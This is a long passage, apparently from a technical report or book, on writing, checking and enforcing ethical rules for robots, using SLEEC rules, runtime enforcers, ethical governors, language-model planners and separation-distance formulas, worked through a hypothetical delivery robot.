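The conflict therefore arises when the alarm sounds in the first two minutes after the fall. If it sounds at minute 3, the robot can wait for the ban to end and still call before minute 5. In their discussion, Calinescu and colleagues say the ban lasts three minutes instead of four, which would limit the conflict to alarms in the first minute. They also say the conflict arises if the alarm sounds within three minutes of the fall, which does not follow from either ban length.

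They repair the conflict by shortening the ban to one minute. The deadline for any alarm after the fall then comes after the ban ends, so the robot can always make the call. However, R3 now protects a refusal for only one minute. After that, none of the three rules stops the robot from calling for help against the person's wishes.

The shorter ban also does not help if the alarm comes before the fall. Suppose the alarm sounds and the robot has not called after 90 seconds, which R2 allows. The person then falls but is fully awake and refuses help. R2 now requires a call within 30 seconds, but R3 forbids one for 60. A robot that calls as soon as it hears the alarm avoids the problem, but the rules do not require it to. Another defeater in R3 could remove the ban whenever a smoke alarm is already sounding. Calinescu and colleagues give the alarm priority when they describe how the robot applies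 its rules, but the printed rules do not.

R3 has a more serious fault, which does not depend on the alarm. A person who is unconscious cannot assent, so the robot must not call for help for four minutes, and R3 never requires it to call afterwards. To fix this, Calinescu and colleagues add a measure, userResponsive, and apply the ban only to someone who is responsive and does not assent. The rest of R3 stays the same, and with both repairs its defeater becomes:

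```
unless ((not humanAssents) and userResponsive)
  then not CallEmergencySupport within 1 minute
```

The robot now needs a new capability. It could ask "Are you okay?" and check for a response.

Good rules do not help if the robot's design breaks them. Calinescu and colleagues describe a possible ALMI design in which the robot finishes its current task before it responds to an emergency. A checking program compares a model of this design with R3 and finds a sequence of events in which the person falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. The person agrees to a call, but five minutes pass before the robot makes it, one minute longer than R3 allows. The engineers then have to change the design.

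### Checking pairs of rules

Two kinds of program check the rules themselves. The first checks rules in pairs. Getir Yaman and colleagues translate each rule into tock-CSP, a process algebra, which is a notation for describing systems that act step by step and interact. In tock-CSP, a special event called "tock" marks the passing of each unit of time. They run two rules side by side and let a shared event happen only if both rules allow it. A model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach, then searches for a state in which nothing more can happen or only time can pass. If it finds one, the rules conflict.

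For example, one rule sends the drone home within a minute if its battery is critically low and the air is cooler than 25 °C. Another keeps it away from home for five minutes after it sounds its alarm, because its operators may be standing there. The model checker finds a conflict in which the battery runs low and the alarm sounds 13 seconds later. When the minute runs out 47 seconds after that, the first rule requires the drone to go home while the second still forbids it.

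The same method finds redundant rules. A rule is redundant if obeying another rule always means obeying it too. For example, the drone has one rule to sound its alarm when it films near a person and another to do so within two seconds. The first rule is redundant because sounding the alarm within two seconds also satisfies it.

Getir Yaman and colleagues expect a robot to have tens of rules, not hundreds, so checking every relevant pair should remain practical. But a program that checks only pairs can miss faults that involve three or more rules. The same algebra can also describe the robot's software, so a model checker can compare a design with the rules, as in the ALMI example.

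### Checking the whole set

Feng and colleagues check all the rules together. Their program translates the rules into first-order logic, which can express statements about every event of some kind or about at least one. It then passes these statements to a satisfiability checker, which searches for a case in which they are all true.

The cases here are traces, meaning timed records of everything that happens and of every measure. Let $R$ be the set of rules and $\mathcal{L}(R)$ the set of all traces that obey every rule in it. Feng and colleagues define the faults as follows:

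- Conflict: the robot can reach a situation that triggers a rule, without having broken any rule so far, and from there no continuation obeys them all. Feng and colleagues call a conflict vacuous if triggering the rule leads to it in every situation, and situational if it does so only in some. The ALMI conflict is situational.
- Redundancy: $\mathcal{L}(R \setminus r) \subseteq \mathcal{L}(R)$. Removing the rule $r$ allows no new behaviour.
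- Insufficiency: $\mathcal{L}(R) \cap \mathcal{L}(c) \neq \emptyset$, where $\mathcal{L}(c)$ is the set of traces containing some undesirable behaviour $c$. The robot can obey every rule and still do $c$.
- Over-restrictiveness: $\mathcal{L}(R) \cap \mathcal{L}(p) = \emptyset$, where $\mathcal{L}(p)$ is the set of traces containing some desirable behaviour $p$. The robot cannot do $p$ without breaking a rule.

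Rules that look harmless separately can be too restrictive together. In one of the paper's examples, a robot must call for support within 10 minutes of a fall and must leave the user within 15 minutes of calling. It therefore has to leave within 25 minutes of the fall, even if people want it to stay with the user for at least 30.

To test whether a rule is redundant, the program searches for a trace that obeys all the other rules but breaks this one. If no such trace exists, the rule adds nothing. To test whether the rules are insufficient, it searches for a trace that obeys every rule but contains the undesirable behaviour. If it finds one, the trace gives the rule writers an example of what could go wrong. When a search finds no trace, the program proves that none exists and uses the proof to highlight the words in the rules that make such a trace impossible.

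The program detects situational conflicts in which other rules directly block a response, but not a more indirect kind, so it may report no conflicts when some exist. The tests for insufficiency and over-restrictiveness also depend on people to list good and bad behaviours.

### What the tools found in published rules

Feng and colleagues tried their program on nine systems, including the ALMI robot, a dressing robot, a drone that looks for tree disease, and software that keeps drivers attentive. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules for these systems and reviewed them by hand before the program checked them.

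The paper's abstract mentions 62 faults, but its results by type add up to 68:

| Fault | Number found |
|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | 0 |
| Situational conflict | 20 |
| Redundancy | 8 |
| Over-restrictiveness | 2 |
| Insufficiency | 38 |

The program also raised six false alarms, all about insufficiency, which Feng and colleagues attribute to overly general descriptions of the undesirable behaviour. Excluding these, more than half of the faults were gaps in the rules. This matters for bystanders because a rule set that omits them has a gap rather than a conflict.

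The conflicts would have been hard to find by hand because each involved two or three rules and arose only when two or three of a system's 20 to 33 measures had particular values. The driver-attention software had eight conflicts among its 28 rules. The ALMI robot, which the paper lists as deployed, had three among its 39.

Running the program took less than a minute for each system on an ordinary laptop, but developing, collecting and evaluating the nine cases took about 140 hours of human work. The rule writers thought that using the program from the start, without the manual review, would have saved them at least ten hours. They added a rule in 60% of their repairs and refined one in 23%. They seldom deleted or merged rules, and they classed one fault as too complex to repair in the session.

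These results show that careful experts leave faults in their rules that a program can find. They are weaker evidence of how well other people would use the program, because the rule writers were co-authors of the paper, though they did not help develop the program. The study also had no control group working without it.

The writers asked for a tool they could use while writing. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) presents such an editor, which four people from different disciplines evaluated. Lawyers and ethicists can seldom read a model checker's output, so *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) uses a large language model to explain each conflict in plain words. The model checker still finds the conflicts, so a poor explanation could mislead the people repairing the rules but could not hide that a conflict exists.

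### Three rules for the delivery robot

The company with the 40 kg delivery robot could begin with three rules, whose times are invented:

```
P1  when PassageBlocked then MakeWay within 5 seconds
      unless childNearby
P2  when PersonObjects then DeleteFootage within 10 seconds
P3  when Contact then not DeleteFootage within 30 days
```

P1, which is for the wheelchair user, says the robot must make way if it blocks someone, unless a child is so close that moving might hurt the child. P2 lets people on the pavement object to the robot's video of them. P3 preserves evidence after the robot has touched someone. The proportionality test determines whether 30 days is justified.

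P1 is insufficient because its defeater cancels the response without replacing it, so the wheelchair user may have to wait as long as the child stands there. A checking program can find this gap if someone has listed as undesirable any situation where a person is stuck and the robot neither makes way nor calls for help. The company can close the gap by extending the defeater to "unless childNearby then CallOperator within 10 seconds".

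P2 and P3 conflict. Suppose the robot bumps into the adult, and 20 seconds later he objects to being on video. P2 requires the robot to delete the footage within 10 seconds, while P3 forbids it to do so for 30 days. A defeater in P2 resolves this:

```
P2'  when PersonObjects then DeleteFootage within 10 seconds
       unless contactOnRecord then LockFootage within 10 seconds
```

The measure contactOnRecord is true for 30 days after any contact. LockFootage lets only someone investigating the collision open the video. The video is not deleted as the adult asked, but nobody can watch it out of curiosity or use it to advertise the robot.

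As with the smoke alarm, the order of events matters. If the adult objects and the robot bumps into him four seconds later, before it has deleted anything, the conflict returns. The new defeater does not help because the robot checked contactOnRecord when he objected, and there had been no contact then. The company could add a defeater to P3 as well, so that the ban does not apply if a deletion is already due:

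```
P3'  when Contact then not DeleteFootage within 30 days
       unless deletionDue
```

The rules are now consistent in either order, but in this rare case the robot deletes video that the adult may need to prove that the robot hit him. Requiring the robot to delete video within one second would make such cases even rarer.

The rules also cannot specify whose footage they apply to. In the language of Getir Yaman and colleagues, events don't have values as measures do, so DeleteFootage is the same event whether the robot deletes pictures of the adult or of the wheelchair user. After a contact with the adult, P2' makes the robot refuse the wheelchair user's request too, even if she was nowhere near the collision. The company owes deletion to each person separately, but the rule can't distinguish one person's objection from another's.

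Engineers could split the event into DeleteClip, for the seconds around the contact, and DeleteOtherFootage, for everything else. If P2 then required only DeleteOtherFootage and P3 banned only DeleteClip, the wheelchair user would get her deletion. A program that checks pairs of rules would find no conflict, because it compares only rules that share an event. But the adult still objects to the clip, and no rule now settles the conflict between him and the company.

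### When a proxy misses the value

A robot that follows these rules responds to the proxy rather than the value behind it. The drone's rule treats air above 35 °C as a sign of fire, so on a hot enough afternoon the drone could film bystanders freely even without a fire. In P2, the event PersonObjects must stand for something the robot can detect, perhaps a spoken phrase such as "don't film me".

Suppose that 100 people mind being filmed. Sixty of them say so aloud, and the robot recognises the words of 45. If it deletes the footage in all 45 cases, it obeys P2, and no checking program will report a fault. Yet it has ignored the other 55, who are likely to include people who speak another language, people who cannot speak, and children who do not know that they can object.

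Townsend and colleagues say that a set of rules about privacy expresses only certain key features of the principle, in a form that a robot can use. They also expect people to revise the rules as new concerns appear. The ALMI team's new measure for unconscious people is a revision of this kind, though it is another proxy. A deaf person who lies awake on the floor and does not hear the question may count as unresponsive, and the robot will then call for help whether they want it or not.

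This is a reasonable defence of proxies as a starting point, but somebody has to notice what the proxy misses before it can be revised. Checking whether the robot follows its rules cannot show what they miss. The delivery company would have to ask people on the pavement whether they had minded being filmed, and then see how many of the objections the robot had detected.

### Who writes the rules, and for whom

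The people a robot passes seldom help to write its rules. Potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped to define ALMI's tasks, which makes sense for a robot that works mainly with one person at home. The eight people who wrote the 233 rules for Feng and colleagues were chosen for their professional expertise. A company that follows these examples might consult customers, lawyers and an ethicist about a pavement robot without speaking to any wheelchair users who have to get past it.

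Townsend and colleagues want wider consultation than this, including with advocacy groups, community leaders and members of the public. They note that participation can reduce harm to vulnerable and marginalised people. They do not expect everyone to agree. They write that some moral conflicts may have no solution, but that the consultation process still makes the resulting rules legitimate.

This argument only partly applies to bystanders. A wheelchair user on the company's panel can tell the engineers things they would otherwise miss, such as how much room a chair needs to turn. But she can waive only her own claims, not those of other wheelchair users the robot encounters. Consultation can make the rules better and fairer, but it does not give the company the consent of people it did not consult.

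### Consistent rules that are still unjust

A rule set can pass every check for conflict and redundancy and still let a robot treat people badly. The quickest way to remove the conflict over footage is to delete P2, which leaves the remaining rules consistent but means that nobody can object to anything. The test for insufficiency would reveal this problem only if someone had listed "a person objects and the robot keeps the footage" as undesirable, and a company that wanted to keep footage would have little reason to list it.

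The researchers accept that checking has this limit. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which translates SLEEC rules into logic that common robot software can process, calls an ethical review of the entire system "essential" even when the rules are in place. Townsend and colleagues recommend human rights and data protection impact assessments to find concerns the rule writers missed.

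A company could also be required to base its list of undesirable behaviours on the rights, with at least one entry each for bodily integrity, privacy, equal treatment, free passage and dignity, so that it could not pass the test by leaving a right out. Some entries would be easy to write, such as colliding with someone or blocking a wheelchair user. An entry for equal treatment would be much harder, because a SLEEC rule responds to one trigger at a time, while discrimination may show only when someone compares how the robot has treated many people.

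## Enforcing the rules while the robot runs

A consistent set of rules takes effect only when part of the robot applies it. Engineers usually give this job to a program called the runtime enforcer, which is separate from the software that plans what the robot does next. The planner proposes an action, and the enforcer checks it against the rules and the sensor data. The enforcer then passes the action to the motors, changes it or blocks it.

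Suppose the delivery robot's planner proposes to pass the child at full speed. This would break the company's own speed limit near children, so the enforcer lowers the speed and keeps the route unchanged. If the planner proposes to wait for the customer by parking across the pavement, no small change would fix the problem, so the enforcer blocks the action.

Keeping the two programs separate lets the company check a small enforcer thoroughly even if nobody can check the planner. The company can also change a rule without rebuilding the planner. But the enforcer depends entirely on data from the sensors and other software, and many of its failures start with errors or gaps in that data.

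### Ethical governors

According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018), researchers generally credit the first program of this kind to Ronald Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech. In 2009, Arkin's team described an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons that intercepted commands from the weapon's planning software. If a command could kill, the governor gathered evidence about the situation, put it into logical form, and tested the command against prohibitions and obligations from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. It vetoed any command that broke a prohibition or left an obligation unmet. If the command passed, the governor looked for the weapon, targeting pattern and release position most likely to hit the target with the least harm to anything else.

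Arkin's group assumed that the weapon could accurately tell targets from other people in the confusion of battle. In their case studies they supplied this information in advance, so they tested the governor's reasoning but not the hardest task, identifying the targets.

Arkin later adapted the idea to health care with Jaeeun Shim. People with Parkinson's disease often lose control of their facial muscles, so carers can misread them. The new governor detects cues such as raised voices and intervenes with a few words or a gesture. It can start actions, whereas most governors of the time could only veto or rank those a planner suggested. A pavement robot needs both abilities, because a veto cannot make it move if it has already stopped in front of the wheelchair user.

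### The consequence-checking robot of 2015

In 2014, Alan Winfield and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built an enforcer that judged actions by their predicted results. Before the robot moved, a simulator in its control software predicted how each action would affect the robot and the people nearby. In the basic scheme, an outcome scored 0 if the person or robot was safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into a hole. If the people were equally safe whatever the robot did, it chose among the safe actions as usual. Otherwise, it took the action with the least bad outcome for a person.

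The group tried this on e-pucks, small wheeled robots. Other e-pucks played humans heading for a hole. The robot could save a "human" by driving towards it, because the humans' software made them swerve to avoid a collision. With one human, the robot succeeded every time. With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. A robot that rates a fall as worse than a collision (10 against 4) will bump into people to save them, which goes well beyond a duty not to violate their rights.

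Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, then tried to prove that such an engine chooses correctly. They rewrote it in Java, because their model checker works on Java programs, and replaced the laboratory floor with a five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre. The robot could reach any square in one step, while each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at each step.

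The model checker confirmed that the robot always reached its destination. It also confirmed that if the robot believed a human was in danger, and believed it had a safe path to that human, the human never fell into the hole. Dennis and colleagues could not prove that nobody ever fell in, because the second human sometimes did. The robot always began by moving to the far corner, which sometimes left the hole between it and that human. A second checker, which calculates probabilities, found that the second human fell into the hole about 72% of the time and the first human never did.

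They also tested the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, and each could have any combination of four bad outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision and the robot in a collision. The checker went through every combination and proved, in simplified notation:

$$\Box\,\big[\,(S(a_1) \wedge H(a_1)) \rightarrow (H(a_2) \wedge H(a_3) \wedge H(a_4))\,\big]$$

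Here $\Box$ means "always", $S(a_1)$ means that the engine selects action $a_1$, and $H(a_1)$ means that it predicts $a_1$ will end with a human in the hole. The engine therefore selects an action that it predicts will end this way only if it predicts the same result for every other action.

The proof depends on several assumptions. $H$ stands for a prediction, so a person can still fall if the simulator is wrong, even though the theorem holds. The engine looks only one action ahead, so it may choose a safe action that leaves only harmful ones for the next step. It treats an outcome as equally bad in every context, and people must set its priorities beforehand. The theorem applies to the Java version, not the program that ran on the e-pucks.

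### SLEEC@run.time and its nine rules

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, from April 2026, presents an enforcer for SLEEC rules called SLEEC@run.time. It works in a loop that engineers call monitor-analyse-plan-execute:

1. Monitor: one component turns raw sensor values into the conditions that the rules use. A reading of 26 °C or more, for example, becomes "the room is too warm".
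2. Analyse: when a condition changes, the enforcer works out which rules now apply.
3. Plan: it produces a list of obligations, such as alerting a nurse.
4. Execute: another component translates each obligation into tasks. The robot's own task manager carries them out in place of what it had planned.

The enforcer holds the rules as an abstract state machine, a program made of "if this condition, then this update" instructions that can all take effect in the same step. A rule with a trigger C0, two exceptions C1 and C2, and three possible responses O0 to O2 becomes:

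```
if C0 and not C1 then O0
else if C0 and C1 and not C2 then O1
else if C0 and C1 and C2 then O2
```

To catch conflicts between rules, engineers add conditions that must always hold and test the model with random inputs. One such condition is that the robot is never required to open and close a door in the same step. The enforcer runs the same model that the engineers check, and they can load a new version without stopping the robot.

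The nine rules are for a humanoid robot that helps people with diabetes exercise and keep to a diet in a rehabilitation centre. Three cover the start of a training session, including whether to close the door for privacy when the room is hot. Two cover when to encourage a patient and when to leave them alone. One allows the robot to share a patient's data with someone who asks, unless the patient has not consented or the person has no authority to see it. The last three cover snacks, waking patients for meals and requests for food outside the diet.

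All nine rules protect the patient, who is the robot's user. Bystanders benefit only from the data rule, under which a person whose request is refused gets an explanation. The four experts who reviewed the rules were computing researchers who had published on SLEEC rules, and no patients or nurses took part.

In the main trial, the researchers generated 750 random combinations of conditions and fed them to the enforcer in place of sensor readings. A small wheeled robot stood in for the humanoid, and the enforcer ran on a workstation connected to it by Wi-Fi. The enforcer produced the expected obligations in all 750 cases. The robot received its instructions an average of 76.1 milliseconds after conditions changed, and the delay never exceeded 104 milliseconds. Running the rules took 1.68 milliseconds on average, and passing messages between programs probably accounts for much of the rest.

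The researchers also generated 110 artificial rule sets, the largest with 60 rules of 20 clauses each. The running time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, so twice as many clauses took about four times as long. A set about as large as the 39 rules of a published self-driving car example took only 15 milliseconds to run.

These delays are short enough for rules about footage or explanations. But a delivery robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels 11 cm in 76 milliseconds, so it needs a faster system, closer to the motors, to avoid collisions.

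The trial on ARI, a real humanoid robot, was much smaller. It covered one exercise rule, under which the robot showed a patient the next exercise or asked how they wanted to continue. The ARI prototype does not yet enforce delays or deadlines, so it could not have enforced the delivery company's rule about deleting footage within 10 seconds.

The 750 correct results show that the enforcer carries out the rules as written, but one rule looks dangerous. At mealtimes the robot reminds a patient who is not ready to eat. If the patient is asleep, it wakes them gently. If they are in the dreaming stage of sleep, it lets them sleep and informs a nurse. If they are at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), it alerts a nurse.

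In the state machine, an exception counts only if every exception before it also applies. (In the language of Getir Yaman and colleagues, the last exception that applies counts, regardless of the others.) The robot therefore alerts a nurse to a risk of hypoglycaemia only when the patient is asleep and dreaming. A patient who is awake and at risk gets a reminder to eat. The tests cannot reveal this because their expected answers follow the same logic. The paper describes the same ordering in the exercise rule as deliberate and leaves severe physical problems to the robot's main software, but a nurse reading the mealtime rule would probably expect an alert.

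An engineer can also build the rules into the robot's ordinary code. In *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems*, Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026) give each task several versions, one for each exception, and the software switches to the version that fits the situation. They report no measurements. With this approach, a task runs unrestricted if its developer forgets to write the alternatives, whereas a separate enforcer can check every task.

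### Watching an action after it starts

A person can step in front of a robot after the enforcer has approved its move. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines checks before an action with monitoring that continues until the action ends.

In this design, the planner must request a named capability, such as grasping. Each capability comes with a declaration of the permissions it needs, how risky it is and how to undo it. The enforcer first checks whether the robot may use that capability in its current surroundings. It then checks the details of the request and either allows it, modifies it, denies it or refers it to a human. Once the action begins, the watcher can pause it, stop it, reverse it or hand control to a person. For example, when a robot fetches an object in a shared workspace, the enforcer may allow the grasp but limit its force and speed.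 If someone comes close, the watcher pauses the arm until they leave.

Qin and colleagues compared this design with five alternatives in a simulation of a robot arm on a mobile base, with 1,000 random trials for each:

| Method | Unauthorised requests blocked | Violations detected during an action | Violations after which the action continued unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcer | 0% | 0% | 100% |
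| Fixed rules, checked beforehand | 59.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Safety checks inside each capability | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% |
| Fuller checks beforehand (two versions) | 96.2% | 0% | 100% |
| Fuller checks and a watcher | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% |

The full design also recovered from 90.7% of failures such as a blocked path or a failed grasp, against 58% for the best alternative.

A check made beforehand cannot detect what happens later, so the argument for a watcher does not depend on these numbers. The detection rates are weak evidence because they largely follow from the simulation settings. The researchers gave each of four simulated environments a fixed probability that the watcher would notice a violation. These probabilities average 60%, and the watcher detected 61.3% of violations.

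The lowest score, 24.8%, was for detecting people who came too close. The watcher checked for them only in the environment designed for sharing with people, one of the four, where its detection probability was 90%. A quarter of 90% is 22.5%, so the score mostly reflects how often the check was switched on, not how well a real camera finds people. If a delivery company left its robot in a testing mode with the same settings, the watcher would not check for people on the pavement, which could be dangerous.

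The design never blocked a legitimate request in simulation. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the simulation's clear line between permitted and forbidden requests, and they expect mistakes in real use.

### When a language model makes the plan

A conventional planner chooses from actions that engineers have listed, but a language model, or a vision-language model that also processes camera images, can turn "tidy the hall" into steps that nobody listed. Engineers cannot write a "when X then Y" rule for every such step, so some write general rules in ordinary language, known as a robot constitution, and have a language model judge each proposed task against them. AutoRT, a Google DeepMind system that directs many robots at once, filters out unsafe tasks this way before the robots begin.

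A constitution can cover cases that its writers did not foresee, such as a child asleep under a pile of coats. But engineers who rely on one cannot obtain the kind of proof that Dennis and colleagues did, because they cannot test a language model on every possible description of a hallway.

The simulation by Qin and colleagues included an imitation of AutoRT, one of the two versions in the fourth row of the table. It blocked 96.2% of unauthorised requests, the same share as their own design, only because they gave both the same fixed checks. The result therefore does not show how well a language model would apply a written constitution.

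Benchmarks test a model's judgement more directly. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, first released in 2025, draws partly on hospital injury reports and tests whether models recognise situations and instructions that could hurt someone. SafeAgentBench gives household robots' planners dangerous tasks to see whether they refuse. Qin and colleagues report that the most cautious system refused only 10% of them. That result predates the models of late 2026, so it is a poor guide to what they would refuse. The same paper reports that RoboGuard, which checks a language model's whole plan before the robot starts, reduced the share of unsafe plans that robots carried out from 92% to below 2.5%.

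Scores like these do not carry over directly to a pavement, where a robot has to detect a child before it can judge the danger. When a test describes the danger in words, the model only has to judge the description.

For the same reason, the enforcer should not get its facts from the planner. A language model can output "the path is clear" when it is not, so conditions such as childNearby should come from separate detection software.

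Some newer models turn camera images straight into movement, with no separate step, such as "grasp" or "overtake", for an enforcer to check. For these models, Qin and colleagues suggest limiting the movement itself, for example the robot's speed or the area it may enter. Such limits can protect people from physical harm, but they cannot express a rule about whose footage to delete.

The company should use a constitution for a pavement robot only in addition to fixed rules. It can already state some duties precisely, such as not hitting people, so it has no reason to rely on a model to interpret them.

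### What a proof covers

Qin and colleagues prove that no request can reach the robot's motors without passing both of their advance checks. The proof assumes that the motors accept commands only from the enforcer. This would be false for the delivery robot if the employee's radio link controlled the wheels directly. The company would then have to route the employee's commands through the enforcer too, or accept that the proof does not apply while the employee is driving.

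The proofs and tests in this section all cover only part of how a robot responds to events around it. The sensors and detection software report an event on the pavement, the enforcer selects an action, and the robot carries it out. The proof by Dennis and colleagues and the 750 tests of SLEEC@run.time cover only the step from reported events to selected actions. They do not show that the reports are true or that the robot can carry out the selected action, such as braking in the rain.

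Dennis and Fisher proposed in 2018 that engineers give the robot several evidence-gathering programs, one each for matters such as safety and privacy, and a single arbiter that uses their evidence to choose what the robot does. They point out that engineers could then prove the arbiter correct and check the accuracy of the other programs separately.

A perfect enforcer can still leave many people unprotected. Suppose, with invented figures, that the delivery robot meets 500 people a day and its detector misses 2% of them. Then

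$$500 \times 0.02 = 10$$

people a day pass a robot that does not register them. No rule about people applies to them, so the robot does not slow down, make way or blur their faces. Most will walk past unharmed, but the enforcer has done nothing for them, and better rules would not help.

The company could add a second sensor. If it misses 5% of people and its errors are independent of the detector's, both will miss the same person 0.1% of the time, or once every two days. But errors often have a common cause, such as a parked bicycle that hides a child from both sensors. A detector may miss people in some groups more often than others, which would make the 2% miss rate a matter of equal treatment as well.

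### When stopping does harm

Another way to protect the ten is to make the detector more sensitive, so that it reports a person even when the evidence is weak. The robot will then also stop for shadows and shop-window dummies. Engineers often treat stopping as harmless. Qin and colleagues, whose design stops the robot if the enforcer crashes, concede that this can cause failures when time is short.

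Stopping can also violate a right. If the robot halts in the middle of the pavement, it leaves 0.6 m on each side, which is too narrow for the wheelchair. On a road crossing, a stopped robot could force people into traffic.

In a fire, doing nothing can be the worse choice. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a smart-home program that was supposed to get people out of a burning house in the dark. It followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that permits an act with both good and bad effects only if, among other conditions, the good outweighs the bad and the bad effect is not the means to the good one.

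People could leave only if they could see, so the home had to turn on the lights. The developers had given "lights on" a value of −1, because lighting uses electricity, and "people are safe" a value of +10. Although the total was +9, the program ruled out the evacuation because turning on the lights was both a bad effect and the means of escape.

The program had applied the principle correctly. Dennis and Fisher use the case to argue that having the people concerned approve a set of rules is not enough, because many of them would have missed this consequence. At first, the developers could not agree on a fix. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a later effect of the lights being on, so that it no longer counts as a means of escape. They also recommend testing scenarios where people already know the right answer, for example by checking whether the home always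 evacuates in a fire.

The delivery company should include scenarios in which the robot must act and ones in which it must hold back. It should also replace a plain stop with a safer fallback wherever it can. The robot could pull up against the wall, for example, leaving 1.2 m free, enough for the wheelchair. The robot may have to do this after the enforcer has crashed, so it needs a simple backup controller that can check for people and move without the enforcer. Qin and colleagues cite an older design called Simplex, in which a simple, well-tested controller can take over from a more capable but less reliable one.

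### Who may override the enforcer

Qin and colleagues describe five kinds of human authority over a robot: approving every action beforehand, approving only the risky ones, interrupting the robot at any time, taking control of it, and only reviewing what it did. In their simulation, the enforcer blocked every risky request that lacked approval, and all such requests went ahead when they removed this check. They generated the approvals at random, so the result shows that the check works but not whether a tired employee would approve the right requests.

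To protect bystanders, an override that permits a blocked action needs much tighter limits than one that makes the robot more cautious. The company can let almost anyone interrupt the robot, perhaps with a button on the lid that makes it stop beside the wall. The employee on the radio link can set aside a rule that protects only the company, such as one against leaving the delivery area, but not a rule against pushing people, because only the pedestrian can waive the claim not to be pushed.

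Employees still need a way to correct mistakes. Suppose the robot will not make way for the wheelchair user because it has mistaken a dummy in a shop window for a child. It is safer to let the employee correct the report, by marking the dummy as an object, than to let them switch off the rule about children. With that rule off, the robot would ignore a real child who came round the corner. Once the report is corrected, the enforcer applies the same rules and the robot makes way.

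### What the log must hold

If the wheelchair user complains a week later that the robot blocked her for four minutes, somebody must be able to check her account and the company's. Dennis and Fisher wrote in 2018 that people tolerate a satnav that chooses an odd route without explanation, but are less likely to accept a system that violates their privacy and cannot provide a reason. They cite Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka's proposal for an "ethical black box" from which investigators could reconstruct a robot's decisions.

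The log in the design of Qin and colleagues records what the planner proposed, what the enforcer decided, what happened during the action, any alerts and human interventions, and the outcome. To settle the complaint, an investigator would need the following:

- The conditions reported to the enforcer, with exact times. These show whether the robot registered her at all.
- The version of the rules in force. An enforcer such as SLEEC@run.time can load new rules while the robot runs, so last week's decision may make no sense under today's rules.
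- The planner's proposal, the enforcer's answer and the rule behind it. These show whether the planner ever tried to make way.
- The position and speed of the wheels. These show what the robot did, which may differ from what the enforcer told it to do.
- Every override or corrected report, with the name of the employee responsible.

Even this may not be enough, because if the detector missed the wheelchair user, the log will show an empty pavement and a robot that obeyed every rule. The wheel data would at least confirm that the robot stood there for four minutes. To show that someone was waiting, the company would need evidence that does not depend on the detector, such as a short video clip saved whenever the robot stands still for more than 30 seconds (an invented figure). Such clips would also record people who have no complaint, so the company must justify keeping the clips.

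The company controls the log and has an interest in what it shows. It could send an outside body a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code calculated from the contents. If anyone changed an entry later, the log would no longer match its code. The outside body would need to see the log itself only if someone complained.

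## How distance, force and risk limits protect people's bodies

Engineers have to turn a duty such as "do not run into anyone" into a distance, a speed or a force before an enforcer can compare it with sensor readings. Most of their methods come from factories, where robot arms now often work beside people without a fence. The main document for these robots, the 2016 technical specification ISO/TS 15066, lets a robot either stay far enough from people to stop in time or touch them only gently enough not to injure them.

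### The separation distance

The separation distance is the gap a robot must keep so that it can stop before it touches an approaching person. It depends on four quantities:

- $v_h$ is the speed at which the person approaches the robot.
- $v_r$ is the speed at which the robot approaches the person.
- $t_r$ is the reaction time, from the moment the person comes too close to the moment the brakes start to act.
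- $a$ is the rate at which the robot slows down once it brakes.

During the reaction time nobody slows down, so the robot covers $v_r t_r$ and the person covers $v_h t_r$. Braking then takes $v_r/a$ seconds. The robot's speed falls steadily to zero, so its average speed while braking is $v_r/2$ and it covers another $v_r^2/(2a)$. The person keeps walking and covers $v_h v_r/a$ in the same time. Adding the four distances gives

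$$S = v_h\left(t_r + \frac{v_r}{a}\right) + v_r t_r + \frac{v_r^2}{2a}.$$

Real systems add margins because a robot needs more room in practice than the formula gives. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) includes an intrusion distance, which is how far a hand or foot can get into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) adds the uncertainty in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

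If the robot does not measure a person's speed, engineers assume 1.6 m/s. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) traces this walking speed to ISO 13855, a standard on where to place safeguards around machines. Suppose that the delivery robot reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s² (both invented figures). At its full speed of 1.5 m/s it needs

$$1.6\,(0.2 + 0.75) + 0.3 + 0.56 = 2.38 \text{ m}.$$

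At 0.5 m/s the robot needs only 0.88 m. In the faster case, the person walks 1.52 m of the 2.38 m while the robot reacts and brakes. Stronger brakes therefore shorten both the distance the robot travels while stopping and the time in which the person can get closer.

An industrial arm in *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* moves at 5 m/s but reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops in 100, so it needs a distance of only 0.24 m, excluding the margins for detecting the person. That figure is too low, because it allows 5 cm for stopping, while an arm that slowed steadily from 5 m/s in that time would travel 25 cm. Even with 25 cm for stopping, the arm needs less than a fifth of the distance that the delivery robot needs at full speed. The delivery robot cannot brake as hard as the arm because its wheels would skid. If rain halved its braking to 1 m/s², the delivery robot would need 4.15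 m.

### Passing people on a narrow pavement

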